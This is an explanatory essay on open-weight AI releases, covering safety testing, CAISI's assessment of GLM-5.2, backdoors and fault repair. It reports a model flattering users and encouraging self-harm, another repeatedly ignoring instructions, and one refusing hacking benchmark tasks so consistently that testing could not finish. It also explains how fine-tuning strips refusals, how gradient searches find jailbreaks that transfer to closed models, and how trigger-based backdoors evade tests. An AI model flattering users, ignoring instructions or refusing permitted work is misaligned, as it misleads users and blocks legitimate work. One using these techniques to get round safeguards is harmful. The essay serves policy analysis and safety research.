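# Open-weight AI: the benefits of open testing and the risk of arming rivals

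## Open weights and the dispute over releasing them

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers while the model works through text and other data, until the model can predict that material well, and that the final values hold much of what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the code that runs them has a working copy of the model. The file for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI posted on 27 July 2026, holds 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

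The leading American developers generally keep their best models closed, meaning the weights stay on the developers' own servers. They sell access through an app or an API, which lets other companies' programs send requests and get answers back.

Publishing the weights of a very capable model lets any researcher look for faults that the developer missed. It also gives them to criminals, foreign intelligence services and rival armies, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Developers and governments disagree about which effect matters more.

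### What a download allows

A person using a hosted model sends it text and reads the reply. The developer chooses the filters, can replace the model with a new version overnight, and can close the person's account. Someone who holds the weights is not subject to these controls. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes what holding the weights allows. The holder can run the model on local machines, so a hospital can use it without sending records off-site. The holder can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further to change what it can or will do, or compress it to fit cheaper hardware. Researchers can examine the model's internal activity as it works. They can also keep one version permanently, whereas closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents researchers from repeating experiments on them. Astral Codex Ten's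 *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents ownership as the attraction, since an AI can truly be its user's property only if its weights are open.

Models can be partly open. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models published with all their data and code. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 through its API without releasing the weights. Access also depends on hardware. Hardly anyone owns a machine that can run K3, so most users will rent it. Willison counted seven companies already offering it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. A government, however, could easily afford to buy the machines.

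### Open-weight and open-source

Politicians and journalists often use "open-source" for any model that people can download. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source licences, has a stricter definition. People must be free to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold data that it cannot share, but must still describe that data in full.

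Few famous models qualify as open source. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 with its weights and the code to run it, but the terms prohibited commercial reuse (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). Under Moonshot's licence for K3, a company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use once its group's revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling the model "open weight" rather than "open source".

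With only a model's weights, a tester can measure what the model does and look inside it, but cannot trace a fault back to the data that caused it. Kapoor and colleagues add that without the training data, outsiders struggle to tell whether a model did well on a test because it had already seen the questions. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine.

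### Why a release is final

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year. People were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not reverse the release, whatever problems anyone found.

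Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual users. But people who have already downloaded the file can keep sharing it. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

Some safeguards, such as filters, identity checks and monitoring, work outside the weights, usually on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

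| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | The user can switch them off |
| Identity checks on customers | The developer can require them | None |
| Monitoring and account bans | The developer sees the traffic | The developer sees nothing by default |
| Withdrawal or repair | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only those who choose to update |
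| Refusals trained into the weights | Clever prompts sometimes get round them | They come with the file, but fine-tuning can remove them |

Trained refusals are the only safeguard here that stays with the model when someone downloads its weights, so it matters how well they last. So far they have held up poorly. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They argue that enough further training can defeat any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make removal onerous.

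Closed models are not fully secure. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past the safeguards on AI systems at a high rate, and they warn that closed weights could be stolen, though they knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Publishing the weights, however, is certain to remove the developer's ability to notice misuse and respond to it.

### Marginal risk

None of this shows how much harm a particular release adds. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For example, if an open model gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus that are already on Wikipedia, its release adds almost no risk.

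How dangerous an open model appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. It can look harmless next to a search engine that already finds the same material, but worrying next to a closed model with good monitoring. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask an analyst to name the attacker and the method, describe the existing risk and defences, show evidence of what open models add, consider how easily new defences could follow, and state the assumptions. They checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none could establish on its own that open models had increased the danger. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still fail to compare a model systematically with the existing alternatives.

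The method has a weakness even when analysts apply it properly, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound. In a hypothetical case where each of ten successive releases raises the yearly chance of some attack by 3 percent of its previous level, nobody would block any one of them, yet the chance would end up about 34 percent higher than at the start. Marginal risk also leaves out the benefits of a release, so it is not enough by itself to decide whether to publish, as Kapoor and colleagues say.

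The same open model can add a lot to a petty criminal's capabilities but rather little to those of a rival major power. Without it, the criminal might use a search engine, while the state could build its own model, buy access to someone else's, or steal one.

### From Llama to Kimi K3

In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues surveyed the dangers people attributed to open models and listed seven, including scams, disinformation, cyberattacks and bioweapons. A rival's military strength was not among them. Meta had popularised open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, and the argument was mostly about misuse. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. American export controls had restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that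 the shortage makes open release more attractive, because other companies' data centres can then serve the model. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscribers three days later because it lacked computing capacity. Moonshot's own benchmarks generally placed K3 ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. White House officials said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's most powerful model by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides over* carried reports that Washington was considering a ban or curbs on foreign open models. By then American officials worried both that a rival would use American weights and that American companies would come to prefer Chinese ones.

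### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, a week after K3's debut, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, and the list eventually passed 200 names, though Anthropic's was not among them.

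Much of the letter is about economics: cheaper AI, more competition, and customers who are not locked in to one supplier. The safety argument is shorter. The signatories say that open weights let a broad community examine models, find vulnerabilities, and develop and improve safeguards. They say that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also concede the main objection, which is that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

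The letter offers no measurements to support any of this. It relies on the history of open-source software, where public code has often proved more secure than secret code. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a programmer with the source code can find and rewrite the line that causes a fault, while someone with only the weights has trillions of numbers, usually without the training data or code. The software precedent may still apply in part, but that needs to be shown with evidence.

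Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter on access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He disputed that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years in the best case.

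The word "necessarily" makes the disagreement look larger than it is. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need comparable models, which is a weaker claim than saying defenders will have the advantage. Both sides could accept that whether defenders have the advantage varies by field. Amodei wants to settle the question by testing models before release. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms and warn against "premature restrictions", so they would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model.

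The larger difference is over which danger matters most. Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He ranks badly aligned models and misuse by attackers second. He thinks the first danger does not depend on whether models are open, since the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the People's Liberation Army. He therefore supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He grants that the tests would have to be global to work, with Beijing taking part.

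This ranking fits a rival that builds its own models. It applies less well when an American developer publishes weights that the rival's army then downloads. Openness clearly matters in that case, and how much it matters depends on how good the rival's own models already are.

Both camps have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that wider use of open models sells more of Nvidia's chips. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, that Microsoft rents out the computing power to run them, and that Meta's free models undercut what closed rivals can charge. On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to go public, at valuations that depended on charging for closed models.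 David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

Commercial interest alone does not easily explain the whole dispute. OpenAI signed the letter even though it had much the same share sale to protect as Anthropic. Its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had also just warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism".

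## What outsiders can test when they hold the weights

The signatories of the July letter expect a broad community to examine open models and find their faults. How much those people can find depends on what the developer releases. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of access. With "black-box" access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With "white-box" access, the tester also has the weights, can observe the model's internal activity and can fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, the code and the developer's internal records. They conclude that black-box access allows far less scrutiny than the other two, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had.

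Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets white-box access to it, but usually not the data or the internal records.

### Asking questions

Black-box testing needs little more than an account. A tester can run a standard set of problems, write prompts designed to trick the model, or write a program that searches for such prompts. Because the method works on both open and closed models, it can be used to compare them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a December 2026 comparison in which leading models behaved very differently as autonomous agents, and open-weight models did worst. Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot had posted its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment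 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Testers can find many faults without the weights, just by prompting a model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals on many kinds of request) in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends such black-box access as the minimum any auditor needs. The same methods work on any model design, the results show how the system would behave in use, and the auditor holds nothing that could leak.

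The main limitation of testing a model by asking it questions is that this can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to try. Casper and colleagues add that the tester's choice of questions biases the result, and that a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. On a hosted service, the tester also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

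A tester with the weights can ask the same questions under better conditions. CAISI did so with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists the version, hardware and settings. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's benchmark results to check that it had set the model up correctly. The setup affected the scores, which were 5 to 10 percent lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Another laboratory could repeat CAISI's work on the same weights years from now.

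Outsiders who hold the weights can also test the model without its filters. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's hosted K3, which had a filter, with the official weights running at another company without one. The hosted version also had step-by-step reasoning switched on, while the other had it off, so either the reasoning or the filter could explain a difference between them. Someone running the weights could find out which by switching the reasoning on and leaving the filter out, but Moonshot's customers can't run this test because they cannot remove the filter.

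### Retraining the model

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to. Developers generally train refusals into a model late, after it has learned a great deal from the internet. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of this safety training. A tester who can fine-tune a model can undo its safety training the same way and measure what the model can then do. For an open model this is arguably the most important test, since any serious attacker can retrain it too.

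Retraining also shows whether a safeguard removed dangerous knowledge or only hid it. In their 2026 paper on open-weight models, Casper and colleagues review attempts to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Some greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, but one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss did not work. The results so far suggest that filtering out a whole scientific field gives lasting protection, while filtering out examples of a tendency, such as toxic language, does not.

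If retraining fails to bring out an ability, the model may lack it, or the tester may have had too little data or skill, or not tried hard enough. Fine-tuning settings often take weeks or months to get right, and a tester without the developer's code has to start from scratch.

CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights but tested the model only with its trained refusals in place, and did not try a version with them removed. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompts. The omission is significant because removing the refusals seems to be cheap. For GLM-5.3, the model's successor, it takes a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

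Fine-tuning through a closed developer's API, which OpenAI allows, is a poor way to find the worst a model could do, because the developer picks the training method and can reject the customer's examples.

### Looking inside

A model processes a prompt by turning the text into long lists of numbers and transforming them layer by layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A gradient measures how much a result would change in response to a small change in each number used to compute it.

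Gradients make it much quicker to find inputs that break a model. Suppose a tester wants an image classifier to label a cat as a dog. Let *x* be the image and *L(x)* a score that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The tester computes the gradient ∇*L(x)*, replaces the image with *x* − η∇*L(x)*, where η is a small step, and repeats until the classifier labels the cat as a dog. A tester without the gradient has to alter pixels and check the result, which usually takes far more attempts. Text is harder because a tester can't change a word by a small amount, so researchers use the gradient to pick out promising word changes and then try them.

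These searches produce strings of apparent gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. The strings also work across models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. Open weights therefore help people test and attack closed models too.

Activations can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that panders to its users' politics. A black-box tester can compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but finding no pandering in those conversations is little evidence about untested ones. A white-box tester can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the user's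 politics and so cannot pander to them. This is better evidence, though the classifier might also fail because it is too simple.

The case for white-box attacks is strongest for image models. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive on language models, and that some of the most effective attacks are prompts people write by hand. They also say that thoroughly explaining large models, as opposed to small networks doing simple tasks, is still an open challenge. In 2026, though, Casper and colleagues credited the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

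### Training data and code

Researchers with the training data can sometimes trace a bias to the text that caused it, which a tester with only the weights cannot do. Casper and colleagues cite two studies that found previously overlooked hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in widely used training datasets. Access to the data also makes it easier to check whether someone has poisoned it.

An auditor who has the developer's internal records can see which tests were run and which shortcuts were taken, and then concentrate on what the developer left out.

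An open-weight developer may publish less about its own safety work than a closed one. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and CAISI notes that the company gave no results of its own for hacking, agent security or safeguards. A closed developer can publish long reports on all of these and still withhold the weights. Testers would like both the weights and the reports, but a developer that releases one may not release the other.

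### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the release. It gave GLM-5.2 and leading American models the same tasks. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
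| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported bugs in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 was about level with the other models on science questions, and every model got close to full marks on high-school competition mathematics. GLM-5.2 fell well behind on hacking and on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, so models are unlikely to have seen its problems in training. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI could correct Z.ai's claim more because it had fresh questions than because it had the weights.

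To combine many tests into one scale, CAISI used item response theory, a method from human examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, with a formula in which a model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. Overall, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. A separate estimate for hacking put it level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for all models, so it will misjudge a model that is unusually good at one subject. The separate hacking estimate partly deals with this.

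CAISI then tested what the model would refuse. It wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns to build a working attack, it never refused. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about 6 percent of the time. Even so, GLM-5.2's refusals evidently depend heavily on how the user describes the task. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and in more detail.

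It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent act against its user. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI's automated search for attacks tailored to the model took longer to succeed than on other open models, but less time than on the closed American ones.

All of this is black-box testing. CAISI used the weights to control the test conditions, but its assessment included no fine-tuning or study of activations, which require white-box access.

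### SaferAI's comparison and other tests

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, compared GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking and biology. The Next Web reports that SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the dual-use biology tasks, which involved knowledge that could serve either research or a weapon. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

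SaferAI counted zero refusals from GLM-5.2, while CAISI saw it refuse most malicious requests. Both results are probably right, and the most likely explanation for the difference is the wording. CAISI's 30 requests each stated a bad purpose, whereas its ExploitBench tasks just gave the model a job to do, and the model didn't refuse those either. A reader who saw only one result would get the wrong idea of the model.

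SaferAI could not measure how well Opus 4.7 hacks because the model's refusals left the benchmark unfinished. CAISI avoided most of this problem by testing Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards (those outside the weights) switched off. Researchers who can't get those safeguards switched off can measure an open model's dangerous abilities much more fully than a closed model's. As a result, the open model looks worse in any list of dangerous abilities that testers have demonstrated, even if the closed model has more of them.

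Other testers' results for GLM-5.2 roughly agree with CAISI's. The security firm Irregular, in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, judged it about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, though less reliable. It often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of a break-in but failed to finish the attack, and it solved none of the long scenarios. UK AISI also found it similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. The earliest results were more favorable. Nine days after the release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. These skills differ from completing an attack, so the early results could also be correct.

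When three groups using different tasks reach much the same answer, that answer probably does not depend on any one group's choice of questions. This is perhaps the best evidence for the letter's argument about a broad community, although the tests concern how capable the model is, and none of them found a hidden fault.

### Faults that inspection can miss

Nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, so some faults are hard to find even when testers have all the weights. The most worrying is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only after a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The model passes its tests as long as they don't include the trigger.

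Testers can't try every possible trigger. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 300 million years.

Having the weights makes a backdoor somewhat easier to find. A tester can alter the model's activations directly, without guessing the trigger, and see whether some change brings out bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the faults that this technique is better suited to finding than a search through inputs. But in 2024 they described it as still under active research, and the results they cited as most encouraging came from image models. Testers can also miss the bad behaviour when it appears, because code with a subtle security hole, for example, looks much like ordinary code.

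Testers are more likely to find a trigger when they suspect a particular subject. Someone worried about political influence on a Chinese model could ask it to write the same program many times, changing only whether the customer is in Taiwan or in France, and count how many programs have security flaws. If the true share rose from 20 to 25 percent, the tester would need roughly 1,100 programs for each country to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With the weights, testers can run this experiment cheaply and others can repeat it exactly. A positive result would establish that the trigger exists but not that anyone intended it, because training a model to avoid certain political subjects might degrade its work on anything that mentions them.

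The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee concluded that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They compared the spread of these models to that of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Their conclusion is plausible, but it is not evidence that Z.ai or Moonshot has planted a backdoor, and ordinary tests could miss one in an American model just as easily.

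A model can also pick up a backdoor after its release, which an inspection of the original file cannot detect. Casper and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that open-weight models tend to pass through many hands, and that anyone along the way can add harmful behaviour. The House committees add that companies can rename an adapted model and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

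These limits weaken the claim that people can trust an open model because anyone can inspect it, but they do not count in favour of closed models, which outsiders can inspect even less.

### Deep tests on closed models

A closed developer can allow deep testing without publishing its model's weights. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services, with their trained refusals still on. This was black-box testing, but it went further than an ordinary customer can. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, which can extend to activations, gradients and the versions with the fewest safety measures. Companies are exempt if the model is already proven comparably safe, or if they make reasonable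 efforts and still cannot secure evaluators.

Casper and colleagues argue that testers could run every white-box test remotely, on weights that never leave the developer's servers. If they are right, no individual test requires publishing the weights. However, they admit that designing a service flexible enough for auditors and secure enough for developers is an open problem. Auditors would also need the developer's agreement, which a graduate student with an unusual idea would be unlikely to get. If the weights are published, people can test them without the developer's approval for as long as copies exist.

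### Rivals testing each other's models

A developer is least likely to cooperate with a rival, but a rival can test an open-weight model without the developer's help. CAISI tested a leading model from the Chinese developer Z.ai on American servers, where Z.ai could not see the questions or substitute a better-behaved version.

Companies also test open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, so readers have reason to be wary of the comparison, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the figures for it. Irregular, which does not compete with Z.ai,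 also tested the model. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests.

Chinese researchers do similar work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI45Lab's summary of the project, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, lists hacking, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication as the dangers covered, and says that both open and proprietary models were tested. American testers have more access to their rival's models than Chinese testers do, however, because the best Chinese models are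 mostly open and the best American ones mostly closed. Americans can retrain and take apart China's leading models, while Chinese testers can at most put questions to the leading American ones.

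## Whether faults found in open models are repaired

CAISI's tests in July 2026 showed that GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on how the user words a request. Publishing that finding did not change the copies people were already running. Those copies are repaired only if someone reports the fault to a party that can fix it, that party changes the weights without damaging the model, and users replace their copies. Open-source software projects have fixed faults this way for decades, and the case for open models relies heavily on how well that has worked.

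### The precedent from open-source software

The classic statement of the argument, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", comes from Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which describes how he used fetchmail, an open-source email program, to test ideas drawn from the history of the Linux operating system. His longer version of the rule says that with enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly pin down almost every problem and the fix will be "obvious to someone". The rule therefore covers repair as well as discovery. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applied the argument to AI but focused mostly on discovery, saying that a wider community would catch bugs, biases and safety issues that the developer had missed. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* goes further and lists improved security among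 the benefits that open-weight AI inherits from open-source software.

The Heartbleed flaw is the standard counterexample to the claim that faults in open code are found quickly. It was in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. In March 2012 its developers released a version with a feature for checking that the other computer was still connected. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, sometimes including its encryption keys. Anyone could read this code, yet two years passed before Neel Mehta of Google noticed the mistake. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24 to 55 percent of popular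 encrypted sites were vulnerable. They think a code review would probably have caught the flaw, and they note that OpenSSL received negligible support even though most secure websites depended on it.

The repair went much better. OpenSSL's developers added a check that discards any message whose stated length exceeds its real length. Within a day of the announcement, all but five of the 100 most popular websites were safe. Patching stalled after about two weeks, and nearly two months after the announcement, 3 percent of encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable. When Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of the remaining machines, the patching rate rose by 47 percent.

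The XZ Utils case of 2024 is more favourable to Raymond. XZ Utils is a compression package that many Linux systems include. Two releases, in late February and early March, contained a backdoor that appeared to come from one of the project's own developers. Andres Freund, a programmer outside the project, noticed that remote logins were taking 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 and traced the delay to the malicious code. He reported it on 29 March in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), where he says that he is not a security researcher. Most Linux distributions had not yet adopted either release.

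Freund, an outsider, caught the backdoor through a symptom rather than by reading the public code. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) points out that nothing in the repository looked wrong, because one part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release files and the rest looked like test data. Freund was lucky to notice the symptom, but once he had, he could trace it to particular lines of code.

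These two cases support Raymond's claims about repair better than his claims about discovery. Roughly the reverse is true for AI models. Outsiders have found plenty of faults in open models, but getting them fixed is difficult.

### Reporting the fault

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting faults in AI and consulted 49 experts. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed or which one applied to their finding. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but had no dedicated field for its version or how the person had accessed it, which developers said they need to know to fix a fault. Organisations that receive a report do not pass it on by default, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models has to report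 it to each company separately.

The survey includes developers' own forms only from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all keep their best models closed. Several parties may have modified an open-weight model, so whoever finds a fault also has to work out whether the original developer or a later modifier introduced it. The responsible party may have lost interest by then. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) observes that open models are often research artifacts, not systems ready for deployment.

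Longpre and colleagues worked with Hugging Face and others to build a form that can send one report of a fault to several developers and coordinating bodies. The form should make reporting easier, but it does not oblige anyone to act on a report.

When Freund suspected one of XZ's own developers, he wrote to the security team at Debian, a Linux distribution, and to a mailing list that distributions share. The distributions could protect their users without the XZ project's help. Someone who suspected an AI developer of planting a backdoor could report it to a body such as CAISI or warn a hosting site, but neither could send users a repaired model the way Debian can send out a repaired package.

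### Changing the weights

Heartbleed's fix added a check at a known place in the code, but usually nobody can identify the weights that cause a fault in a model, so repairing it generally means more training. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) describe the cheap methods, fine-tuning and "unlearning" (training a model to forget something), as unreliable. Sometimes these methods only teach the model to hide the fault better. Zingg and colleagues argue that a developer can be certain of removing a vulnerability only by retraining from scratch, which costs far too much to do for every report.

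Repairs can also cause new faults. Casper and colleagues report that changing one belief in a model can alter related ones, and that an edit can interfere with other changes to the same model. The repair methods that best withstand later fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A developer therefore has to repeat much of the original testing after each repair. Programmers also retest their fixes, but they can usually see which parts of a program a changed line affects.

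Some faults are easier to repair than this suggests. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a small patch, equivalent to 50 extra tokens, that the user's software places in front of every prompt. The model's own weights stay the same, and for one version of Llama 2 the patch added only 0.003 percent to their number. They first trained the patch to reproduce a safer model's answers, then to make those answers more likely than the original model's. Patched models came close to the safer ones on toxic language and gender bias, and improved at refusing harmful requests. The patch is small enough to distribute quickly. It helps a company that wants a polite chatbot, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave it out.

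### Replacing the copies

Programs often update themselves or get updates through an app store, but Zingg and colleagues point out that no established system sends fixes to copies of a model. People who run a copy offline may never hear that a fix exists, and those who have fine-tuned their copy may find that the fix is incompatible with it.

Many people are running derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or editing another model. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found about 2,700 labelled derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face. They also compared Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight related models, which scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety. One of the eight was the raw model from before Meta's safety training, and without it the average loss is about 3 points. One derivative scored 6 points higher than the original. The sample was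 not random and included models that people had deliberately made unsafe. Still, the spread in scores suggests that a developer cannot assume a fault or a fix will carry over unchanged from a model to its derivatives.

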